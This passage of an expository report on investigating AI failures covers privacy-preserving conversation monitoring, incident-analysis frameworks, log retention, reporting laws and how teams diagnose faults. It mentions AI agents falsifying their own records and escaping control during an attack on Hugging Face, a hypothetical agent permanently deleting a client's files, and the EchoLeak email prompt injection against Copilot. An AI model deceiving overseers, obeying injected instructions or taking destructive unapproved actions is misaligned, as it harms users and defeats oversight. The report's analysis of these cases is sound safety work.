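Another approach lets staff see patterns in real conversations without reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and groups the descriptions whose numbers are close. A model then names and summarises each group.

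Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

- The model leaves private details out of its description of each conversation.
- The software discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
- The model leaves private details out of its summary of each group.
- A final check removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, Anthropic found no private information in the final groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost is probably not a serious obstacle to this kind of monitoring.

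Grouping conversations can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. In one large group, Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable on its own, but Anthropic investigated further, found that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and removed them.

Anthropic also used Clio to check the automatic classifiers that flag harmful conversations. It had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where the ratings didn't match the classifiers' flags. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. This is an easy way to find mistakes, but it relies on one model's ratings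 being correct. If the model and the classifiers overlooked the same harm, the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is unsuited to finding rare behaviour and can't prove that a pattern is absent. Clio also mainly shows what people use Claude for, not whether the answers are correct. A growing group of conversations about refunds might alert the airline to a problem, but somebody would still have to check whether the deadline in the answers was correct.

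Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In August 2026 it presented a pilot in which outside researchers used it to study how people use Claude, and it published the resulting group summaries. A third-party audit reported that its testers could not identify any users. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) disputes how much reassurance the audit offers. Its tests, run on a local copy of the system with invented medical chats, showed that an outsider could extract private details despite the layers of protection. The paper argues that the audit did not consider the kind of attacker that wider access makes more likely.

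Annamalai and colleagues didn't attack the live system, so their work doesn't show that Anthropic has exposed anyone's conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told them it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. The researchers doubt this will be enough without a formal guarantee, meaning a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal about one person. Tamkin and colleagues had considered such guarantees but thought them difficult to apply to detailed written summaries.

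### Privacy and diagnosis

To protect privacy, a company removes details that link a conversation to a person, but investigators often need those details to diagnose a fault. If the airline's chatbot gives the wrong deadline only to customers who booked in Spanish through the app, an investigator has to know the language, the app and the exact wording. Combined with a timestamp, those details might be enough to identify a customer.

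Minimum group sizes cause a similar problem. Suppose the airline discards every group of fewer than 50 conversations, and its chatbot gives the wrong deadline in 30. Discarding those 30 conversations protects the customers' privacy but also hides the fault.

Anthropic varies Clio's privacy protections by purpose. When it uses Clio for safety work, it omits the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can link the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see the results. Tamkin and colleagues justify this by the need to act against users who break the rules. That reason doesn't obviously cover faults in Claude itself. In 2025, limits on access to conversations slowed Anthropic's engineers as they tried to diagnose such faults.

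Privacy rules also determine whose problems a company can see. OpenAI's study of deployment simulation used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. For privacy or technical reasons, it left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The published Clio results likewise excluded Anthropic's business customers. A fault that appears only when somebody uploads a contract would therefore be missing from OpenAI's sample.

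Outside researchers see even less, and OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model. As a partial substitute, it tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not enough to check a developer's claims with much confidence.

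A company can ask affected users for permission to read their conversations. This respects their choice, but it brings back the bias of voluntary feedback, because users who haven't noticed a fault have no reason to volunteer an example. The company could also keep full records for a short time and log which staff open them, but the records may be gone by the time customers discover a fault weeks later. Once engineers know roughly what conditions to recreate, they can sometimes reproduce a fault with an invented conversation and avoid using private data.

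## What incident investigators need and what the law requires

To recreate a fault, an engineer has to know which model was running, what instructions it had and what it did. Companies differ in how much of this they keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records investigators need to explain why an agent caused harm. Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents but leave most of the explaining to the developers.

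### Three classes of cause

The framework comes from accident analysis in other fields. Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels. The level closest to the accident is the unsafe act, such as a pilot's error of skill. The next three levels are the conditions that made the act more likely, then poor supervision, then the influence of the organisation. Investigators who use the system look for what led to the pilot's mistake.

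Ezell and colleagues put an AI agent in the pilot's place and sort causes into three classes:

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt, harness | Users' approval rewards flattery |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | A web page contains hidden malicious instructions |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent misreads a request |

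Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, and the other two classes help to produce them. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent has to add payments to a website. It might overlook existing code, or fail to realise that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly. It might also build its own form for card details when a safer one is available, or leave out the error handling. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only as a label for visible faults like these, and don't assume that agents think as people do.

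The classes overlap. For example, a reward used in training is part of the system, but it also defines the task. In such cases the researchers advise choosing whichever class best helps to identify a repair. This is sensible, but two investigators might then classify the same incident differently.

More seriously, the framework has no class for supervision or management, the upper two levels of the aviation system. It would have no obvious place for Uber's decision to put one operator in each test car, or for OpenAI's failure to pass on warnings about its agents. Sidhu and colleagues partly fill this gap by proposing that companies also preserve the organisational context, including who approved a change, which safeguards the company had documented and how staff were supposed to escalate a problem.

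### An agent that deletes the wrong files

Suppose an accounting firm asks an AI agent to delete the old drafts in a client's folder, and the agent permanently deletes 300 files, including the client's signed accounts. Ezell and colleagues cite a real accident of this kind, in which an agent with access to a user's computer altered the system until the machine was unusable.

With complete records, investigators might reconstruct this sequence:

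1. Two days earlier, the developer had switched the agent to a new version of the model.
2. The firm's request didn't explain what counted as an old draft.
3. The tool that lists files cut off long names, which hid the word "signed".
4. The agent wrote in its reasoning that any file more than a year old must be a draft.
5. The system prompt told the agent to finish tasks without asking for confirmation, so it deleted the files.

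The first and last items are possible system factors, the second and third are contextual, and the fourth is a cognitive error. These are hypotheses, because the agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, and the new model version may have made no difference. To test them, investigators could repeat the request on a copy of the folder and change one condition at a time. If the agent deletes signed accounts in 12 of 20 runs with shortened names and in none of 20 with full names, the file-listing tool is almost certainly a contributing cause.

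If a record is missing, some of these questions have no answer:

| Missing record | What investigators can still establish | What they can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The files are gone | What names the agent saw, how it read the request, or whether a person deleted some of the files |
| System prompt | What the agent did and the reasons it gave | Whether the developer had told it not to ask for confirmation |
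| Model version | What the agent did and under what instructions | Whether the recent update contributed, or whether a later one has removed the fault |

Without the system prompt, a developer can easily choose the wrong repair, such as retraining the model to ask for confirmation more often when deleting one sentence from the prompt would have been enough. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, led it to bring up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations. Someone who had only the conversations might well have looked for the cause in Grok's training data.

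Not knowing the model version makes the tests harder to interpret. Suppose that the faulty version deletes signed accounts in 20% of runs. Investigators who try the current version ten times and see no deletions may conclude that it is a different, safer version. But the faulty version would also pass ten times in a row with a probability of

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11.

Investigators need 14 runs to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%. If they have to guess among three model versions and two system prompts, they need 14 runs for each of six combinations, or 84 in all. Even then, several combinations might reproduce the fault, and the tests wouldn't show which one the firm had used.

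Security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the weakness, known as EchoLeak, after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether Copilot misclassified the hidden instructions as the user's own or classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Separating outside text more clearly from the user's request might address the first error but would do little about the second. People outside Microsoft therefore cannot judge from the public record whether its fix addresses the cause.

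### How long to keep the records

Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what a company should put in an incident report and what it should keep in case investigators ask:

| Record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it |
| System documentation | Exact version, public documents, settings such as temperature | Training details and a log of every change |
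| Tools | What each tool does, its version and instructions | What the agent did with it, any errors, and its state before and after |

For severe incidents, they also want developers to give investigators secure access to the same model version in the same software environment. The METR and Redwood researchers did not have this access for the main model at OpenAI.

Companies delete many of these records quickly. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers have nothing stored. The accounting firm might not notice that the signed accounts were missing until a tax deadline three months later. By then the logs would be gone, because the firm hadn't broken any rules and the longer period wouldn't apply.

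The researchers recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. The extension helps only if somebody notices the harm before the default period ends. Their other suggestion, to keep logs longer when an agent does riskier work such as making purchases, would help more with harm that takes months to surface.

Longer storage costs money and exposes more private data in a breach, but these objections apply mainly to conversations. A list of model versions, system prompts and tool versions, with the dates each was in use, takes up little space and normally contains nothing about customers, so developers could keep it for years. In the example, the list would preserve two of the three records in the table of missing evidence, though without the conversation investigators still wouldn't know what the agent had seen.

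### One incident and many

Investigators who study a single incident want to know why it happened. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish this from analysis across many incidents, which looks for patterns and may help forecast future failures. A study of the accounting firm's case could identify the shortened file names. A comparison of 500 cases might show that most serious losses involve agents with permission to delete files permanently, which no single case could establish.

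Comparing cases requires far less detail about each one, but people have to record them in the same way, and at present they don't. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, some of which sort incidents by cause and others by harm. Having several is reasonable because they serve different purposes. But volunteers have not applied any of them to the whole collection, so a researcher can't count all the incidents in a category.

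Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the technology of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the scheme fixes this but makes new incidents harder to compare with old ones.

Public databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions. Researchers have used these databases to study which harms recur, how people assign responsibility for them, and where the harms that occur differ from the risks developers expected. The databases are well suited to this work because they can show that a type of failure has happened even if they contain only a fraction of the cases.

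It is hard to learn about the causes of failures from incident databases. One of the schemes used in the AI Incident Database attributes a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". The scheme lets editors mark a cause as "known" or only "potential", but Ezell and colleagues note that more information could have shown, for instance, whether instructions to the people rating the chatbot's answers had introduced the bias. They also relay an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A scheme with too little detail would record both as collisions with the same kind of cause.

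The databases are also a poor guide to how common failures are. Suppose one agent performs 100 million tasks and appears in 40 reports, while another performs two million and appears in eight. The first has five times as many reports but a tenth of the reported failure rate (0.4 per million tasks against 4). Public databases don't record how many tasks each agent performs. Their totals also depend on journalists' interest and volunteers' effort. The AI Incident Database encourages volunteers with a leaderboard of submitters.

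Even the number of incidents can be ambiguous. If the shortened file names lead to deletions at 400 firms, an editor could reasonably record one incident or 400. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an open problem. A database could record one fault and the number of people affected, but usually only the developer could supply that number.

### The duties to report

Laws can require developers to supply information that they wouldn't volunteer. These are the main reporting duties in the EU and California as of December 2026:

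| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authority or the EU's AI Office | Unclear until the delayed rules for high-risk systems apply |
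| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | In force |

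High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 72 requires providers of these systems to monitor them after release under a written plan. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national regulator, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission expected this reporting duty to apply from August 2026.

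In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. But the delay covers only three sections of the Act's third chapter. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, so on a literal reading they have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

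Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of new laws, applies the literal reading to AI in products such as medical devices. It describes the 2026 regulation, which was meant to give companies more time, as bringing forward the monitoring duty for these systems. If this is correct, the regulation left some companies with less time to comply.

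A provider would have good arguments against this reading. The postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, so it is unclear which systems the duty could cover. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. The EU's explanation of the new rules for machinery groups Articles 72 and 73 with the requirements that start in August 2028, which suggests that legislators expected all of these provisions to apply together. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, it would be unwise to count on many reports under Article 73.

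The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, only three months before the first postponed rules apply. The guidance will include a template, but providers won't have to use it.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a reporting template and made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

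Developers of general-purpose AI models can use an EU code of practice to show that they meet their obligations, though signing it creates no legal presumption that they do. Its third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, committed signatories to report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable", along with a root-cause analysis. Such a report is much closer to what investigators need than a bare notice. But under this wording, a company that keeps few records would have less to report, because it could reconstruct little of what happened.

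### What California and New York count

California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

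The last event doesn't require actual harm, so the law covers some near misses, unlike the EU's definition of a serious incident. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow the list is. OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents, but the published accounts report no deaths or injuries, so the third event wouldn't apply. The fourth might, because agents inserted false entries into their own records and the evaluation was designed to test hacking, not deception. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, lists a model's evasion of its developer's control among the routes to catastrophic risk. But lawyers could dispute whether the false entries demonstrated a materially higher risk. None of the other language model failures examined so far, from flattery to the faults in Claude, comes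 close to meeting this definition.

Two other provisions make the law more useful than its definition suggests. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page gives the schedule as every three months or another reasonable interval the developer chooses. These summaries matter because an incident such as OpenAI's can begin with a model the public has never used. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, so the state doesn't have to rely entirely on the companies.

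New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An earlier version tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition instead. Developers can therefore apply one definition in both states, but New York's law will also exclude any incident that California's list omits.

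The accounting firm's lost files would probably trigger none of these duties. An office assistant isn't normally a high-risk system, and 300 deleted files are unlikely to amount to serious harm to property. Some researchers want mandatory reporting of every incident and near miss, because small harms like this one can add up to a large one. That would produce much better data, but regulators might receive more reports than they could read.

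### Reports without independent investigators

A developer can have a duty to report an incident without having a duty to let outsiders investigate it. Under the EU and California rules, the developer tells the authorities what happened and usually supplies the first explanation of the cause. The Commission's template has fields for what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to a later report. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the template identifies a product by details such as its serial number and software version. A provider could fill in those fields for the file-deleting agent without revealing the instruction in its system prompt not to ask for confirmation.

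The EU's AI Office can go further if it chooses. It supervises many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms. The 2026 regulation lets the Office order a company to preserve documents and to explain and give access to its system. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, and it can appoint independent experts to help. Companies that refuse face penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

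These powers are stronger than those METR's researchers had at OpenAI. But the Office opens a formal investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a company has broken the Act, while the NTSB can investigate without such suspicion. A file-listing tool that shortens names may not break any rule, and the Office does not have to find out why the accounts disappeared. Ezell and colleagues also warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse AI incidents in depth.

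Insurers might require investigations where the law doesn't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a large claim. A company that wants to be paid would then have a strong reason to keep its logs. However, most existing policies don't explicitly mention AI agents, and some insurers have begun to exclude them. The reports would also belong to people with a financial interest in the result, since an insurer may save money if the policy doesn't cover the cause.

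### Confidential reports or public ones

The main argument for confidential reporting is that people disclose more when the disclosure can't hurt them. A full account of an incident may contain customers' messages, trade secrets and instructions for repeating an attack. It may also help someone sue the company. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents at all, which would leave investigators without records whether reporting is confidential or public.

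Medicine offers some evidence that pooling sensitive records can work. In the Closed Claims Project, researchers collected data from malpractice claims and used them to develop better practices. Trout and colleagues say this helped cause a sharp fall in deaths. They want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents from public reports and their customers' private data. Many of these authors work in insurance and would benefit from such a database, but that doesn't make the medical precedent less relevant.

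Confidentiality also protects companies from criticism they deserve. If only the developer and a regulator see the evidence, nobody else can point out that they have misunderstood it. Customers and rival developers can't protect themselves against a fault they haven't heard of. SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, already requires California's Office of Emergency Services to leave trade secrets and anything that would compromise cybersecurity out of its reports to the legislature and governor. A developer could easily call its system prompt or training data a trade secret, and the cause of a failure often lies there.

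Supporters of publication can point to outsiders' contributions, such as the audit of Claude Code's session files. Publication also pressures companies to finish repairs. But it can make companies less candid, and removing names isn't always enough to protect users, as the tests on a copy of Clio showed.

Disclosure rules can vary by incident and by record. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, similar to US rules for cyberattacks on listed companies, and a voluntary, anonymised database for other incidents. They would model the database on NASA's reporting system for aviation and have NIST run it. Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing part of the data from confidential investigations, or regular summaries of trends. In the accounting firm's case, a public report could include the model version, the shortened file names and the instruction not to ask for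 confirmation, while keeping the client's accounts private.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. If a report described a coding agent with millions of users and a fault that began on a particular date, most readers in the industry could guess whose it was. An anonymous channel may therefore work better for individual employees, who are harder to identify, than for their companies.

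## When an investigation needs a team

Good records and a duty to report don't explain a failure. Somebody has to work through the evidence, and a company has to decide whether to give that job to one person or to several. The cases examined so far differ in how widely the necessary facts were spread. In this table, the time runs from the first harmful event or change to a published account of its causes, so it overstates how long the diagnosis itself took:

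| Case | Layers involved | Who held the decisive facts | Time to a published account | Did investigators need outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | Driving software, disabled brakes, operator, company oversight | Uber (software logs) and a streaming service (phone use) | 20 months | Yes, to compare the records and judge the company |
| Flattering GPT-4o | Training rewards, release tests | OpenAI's training staff, while its testers had noticed the symptom | 5 days, or 8 for the detailed account | No, though users' complaints helped |
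| Claude, 2025 | Request routing, server settings, compiler | Anthropic engineers with different specialities | 6 weeks | Yes, for users' reports |
| Claude, 2026 | Default effort, harness, system prompt | Anthropic's engineers and users with reproducible examples | 7 weeks | Yes, for those examples |
| Goblins | Training reward, reused training data | OpenAI staff with access to traffic and reward scores | Over 5 months | No, though users' complaints prompted the first count |
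| Hugging Face attack | Training, test environment, scoring rules, security response | OpenAI's researchers, its security staff and Hugging Face | Nearly 7 weeks | Yes, to help trace the attack and check OpenAI's account |

The NTSB's inquiry was the slowest and the broadest, covering Uber's management and Arizona's regulation as well as the car. The fastest inquiry produced only what OpenAI called an early assessment. The goblin case came closest to being solvable by one person, because OpenAI had all the important evidence in its own records.

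The table can't show how often failures need a team, because it includes only cases with published investigations, and an engineer who finds a wrong setting in an afternoon seldom publishes a postmortem. To judge the claim about teams, it helps to look at the reasons for it and at evidence from other fields.

### Why one person's knowledge runs out

David Woods of Ohio State University, who studies how people manage complex systems, makes a well-known argument for teams. He holds that as a system becomes more complex, "the accuracy of any single agent's own model of that system decreases rapidly". SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* opens with this line and describes a March 2017 workshop where about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State compared software failures.

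The consortium calls this statement Woods' theorem, but it is a generalisation without a proof. The reasoning is that engineers can't observe running software directly. They see logs, charts and the results of commands, and use a mental model of the system to infer the rest. The software keeps changing, so their models go out of date, and people who work on different parts have different models. When an interaction between parts causes a failure, there may be no one with an accurate model of all of them.

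In one of the workshop's three cases, a group of servers started so slowly that simple commands took minutes. The main server and the network both looked normal. The trouble began when a separate program that collected log messages fell behind. Messages backed up on the main server and slowed its logging. The slow logging would normally have mattered little, but the company had installed a tool that recorded every command its operators typed, and each command hung while the tool waited to write to the log.

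Nobody could explain the slow commands without knowing about the log collector, the backlog and the recording tool. The responders considered a cause outside the main server only late in the incident. In another case, staff set up a single test server, believing this couldn't affect any others, but their change installed an incompatible program on several hundred servers.

The SNAFUcatchers consortium found that the response to each incident it studied began with one or two people and grew quickly as they realised how serious the problem was. But the companies chose the incidents themselves, and in each one the responders prevented or limited an outage. The consortium did not compare these incidents with faults that engineers solved alone, and nobody measured how accurate anyone's mental model of the system was.

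Woods' argument is weaker when the fault lies in a part an investigator knows well, because a poor understanding of the whole system then does no harm. Investigators can also learn about the parts they don't know. One participant said that engineers' collective skill lay in updating their model of the system efficiently, rather than in starting with a good one. The argument is therefore strongest for faults that involve several parts and must be explained before one person has time to learn about all of them.

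### A model of pooled knowledge

A simple calculation illustrates both the benefit of pooling knowledge and its main weakness. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a diagnosis requires four facts, and that each person knows each fact with a probability of 0.5, independently of everyone else. The probability that one person knows all four is

0.5^4 ≈ 0.06.

In a team of four, the probability that at least one member knows a particular fact is 1 − 0.5^4, or about 0.94. The probability that the team has all four facts is

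(1 − 0.5^4)^4 ≈ 0.77.

This assumes that people say everything they know. Now suppose that a member who knows a fact mentions it only half the time. Each person then supplies a given fact with a probability of 0.25, and the probability that all four facts come up is

(1 − 0.75^4)^4 ≈ 0.22.

The advantage of a team depends on how many facts the diagnosis requires:

| Facts needed | One person | Four people who share everything | Four people who share half |
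|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 94% | 68% |
| 4 | 6% | 77% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 60% | 5% |

Getting people to share what they know helps more than adding people. Eight people who share half of what they know have all four facts 66% of the time, less often than four people who share everything.

The calculation overstates the advantage of teams because it assumes that their members know different things. Four engineers with the same training and access may all know the same two facts, and together they would do no better than one of them. The calculation also assumes that investigators can't look things up. A lone investigator who can find each fact with a probability of 0.94 will have all four about as often as the team that shares everything. This is probably why access mattered more than the number of people in the goblin investigation.

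### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists have found that groups are often bad at sharing what only one member knows. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student president. The full information clearly favored one candidate. When every member had read all of it, 83% of the groups chose that candidate.

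In other groups, each student read only part of the information. The four members together had all of it, but the experimenters had divided it so that the best candidate looked weaker than a rival to most of them. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate. Members talked mainly about facts that everyone knew and reasons for the choice they already favoured.

Later experiments support this result. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups whose members had different pieces of the information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups where everyone had all of it. Groups that discussed more of the information that only one member had tended to make better decisions.

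These experiments typically involve short discussions of an invented case, and the participants can't look anything up. Investigators can reopen the logs and test an explanation, so they should have less trouble combining what each of them knows. But OpenAI had a similar problem before the attack on Hugging Face. Its researchers and security staff each knew part of what the agents were doing, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't have both parts.

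Employees, unlike students in an experiment, may also stay silent out of fear. IT Brew's *How to conduct a postmortem that makes a company better* cites a VikingCloud survey of 200 security and IT professionals, which found that 47% of incidents went unreported because people feared the professional consequences. In a Bitdefender survey of 1,200 people, 55.2% said they had been told to keep a breach confidential. Both companies sell security products, and the surveys cover security incidents in general rather than AI failures. Even if the true figures are much lower, an investigator can't assume that people will volunteer what they know.

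To draw out this information, Jason Lewkowicz of the consultancy Accenture likes to question a whole team at once, because colleagues build on each other's answers and people with different responsibilities raise new issues. But the experiments suggest that a group discussion can easily settle on what everybody already knows. An investigator could guard against this by collecting a separate written account from each person before the meeting. John Mumford of the consultancy Fellsway Group asks people what information they were unable to obtain or provide. That question might have been useful at OpenAI, because it can bring out facts that failed to reach the people who needed them.

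### Independence from the people who decided

A team may share everything about its software but say little about its managers. SNAFUcatchers found that companies' own postmortems focused on technical details and rarely examined staffing, management or the pressure to release products. After large losses, or when regulators were involved, some postmortems became "little more than staged events" at which people read out approved statements and avoided certain topics.

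Adding more employees to a meeting won't help an investigation if they all know which topics to avoid. Independence depends far more on who appoints the investigators and who can punish them than on how many there are. One outsider with the power to demand records could learn more about a manager's decision than ten of that manager's staff.

But an outsider usually understands the system poorly at first and needs help from insiders, so an independent investigation tends to need a team even when one person leads it. The NTSB's party system is one way to organise such a team.

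How much independence an investigation needs depends on what is in dispute. Nobody's reputation depended much on which instruction in Anthropic's compiler returned the wrong numbers. But Uber's managers had decided to remove the second person from each test car, so they would have been poor judges of whether that decision contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death. SNAFUcatchers observe that blaming an event on human error is convenient for an organisation because it faults one individual and clears everybody else. An internal inquiry at Uber could easily have blamed the Tempe crash on the operator's phone use and looked no further.

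### The case for a single owner

A single owner is one named person who answers for a system and can stop it. The arguments for having a single owner are about speed, authority and responsibility.

Coordination takes time, especially from the people who can least spare it. SNAFUcatchers describe the dilemma of engineers who are already working on a fault when others arrive to help. The newcomers may speed up the diagnosis, but someone has to brief them, assign them work and track what they find. Suppose an engineer could solve a problem alone in 90 minutes, and six colleagues join at different times, each needing a ten-minute briefing from the engineer. The briefings take an hour, so the colleagues speed up the repair only if they save more than an hour of the engineer's remaining work.

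Delay may be a bigger problem when the system under investigation uses AI. In the summary of her QCon San Francisco talk, *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026), Vanessa Huerta Granda of the lending company Enova points out that developers keep updating models, changing prompts and giving agents new tools. The system may have changed by the time investigators have explained an incident and the company has acted on their findings. She gives no data on this. Developers can reduce the problem by preserving the old version, and a late report can still be useful if it deals with management, as the NTSB's recommendations after the Tempe crash did.

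The cases better support the argument about authority, since an owner who heard the warnings and had the power to act on them might have prevented both the flattering update and the attack on Hugging Face. Clear responsibility also helps, because when several teams each see a small part of a problem, each can reasonably assume that another team is dealing with it.

These arguments are mainly about stopping harm rather than explaining it. To halt a test or order a rollback, the owner needs authority and a rough idea of the danger, but doesn't need to know the cause. The owner may be the wrong person to lead the investigation afterwards, because it will probably examine the owner's decisions. A lone owner can also fail, as Uber's operator did when she was looking at her phone, even though she had clear responsibility and the power to stop the car.

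### One commander and several specialists

Incident command gives a team a single leader. Fire services in California developed it in the 1970s, after wildfires in which separate agencies had struggled to work together, and software companies later adapted it. The incident commander sets priorities, assigns tasks and makes the urgent decisions. Specialists diagnose and repair the fault and report to the commander, who doesn't have to know more about the system than they do.

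Consider again the airline whose chatbot gives customers the wrong deadline for refunds. A commander might:

1. send all refund questions to human staff before anyone knows the cause;
2. have one engineer save the chatbot's version, system prompt and a sample of its conversations;
3. ask another to check which policy documents the chatbot retrieved, and a third to compare its answers with those of the previous version;
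4. put a customer service manager in charge of informing the rest of the company and contacting the affected customers;
5. pass the evidence, once the wrong answers have stopped, to an investigator who had no part in approving the update.

The manager in the fourth step protects the engineers' time. SNAFUcatchers note that the people attempting a repair are usually best able to estimate how long it will take. Repeatedly asking them for estimates slows the repair, but the rest of the company needs those estimates to plan.

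A commander can also get specialists to share more of what they know by questioning each one directly. In the earlier illustration, if questioning led people to mention 90% of the facts they know, up from 50%, a team of four would have all the facts 68% of the time instead of 22%.

Small groups may not need a formal commander. In the workshop's cases, people did little explicit coordination. They took on roles without being asked, and technical leaders emerged quickly. But these were experienced colleagues who could see or message one another. Informal arrangements are less likely to work when the facts are spread across departments that rarely talk to each other, or across two companies.

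The NTSB's investigations have a similar structure, but its specialists have months to establish the cause and no service to restore.

### One person with AI assistants

An AI assistant might give one investigator much of the knowledge that would otherwise require a team. Researchers have been testing how well language models diagnose software failures since before most of the incidents discussed here, and the models' results have improved quickly.

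Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) is a benchmark of 335 failures in three companies' systems, with over 68 GB of logs and measurements. A model receives the data for a half-hour period and must identify some combination of when the failure began, which component caused it and why. It gets full marks only if every requested item is right. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) covers 59 incidents in Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. A model scores zero if it misses any of the true causes, and loses marks for each wrong cause it adds.

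Several groups have since tested newer systems. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ran general-purpose coding agents on OpenRCA. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary software to pick out the unusual measurements first, so the language model only had to interpret them. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to OpenRCA with 500 failures, and it also records how each fault spread. Artificial Analysis publishes the current scores for Kubernetes on an online leaderboard, the *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

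| Benchmark | System tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, January 2025 | Microsoft's RCA-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% |
| OpenRCA, August 2026 | RCA-Agent with GPT-5.5 | 31.8% |
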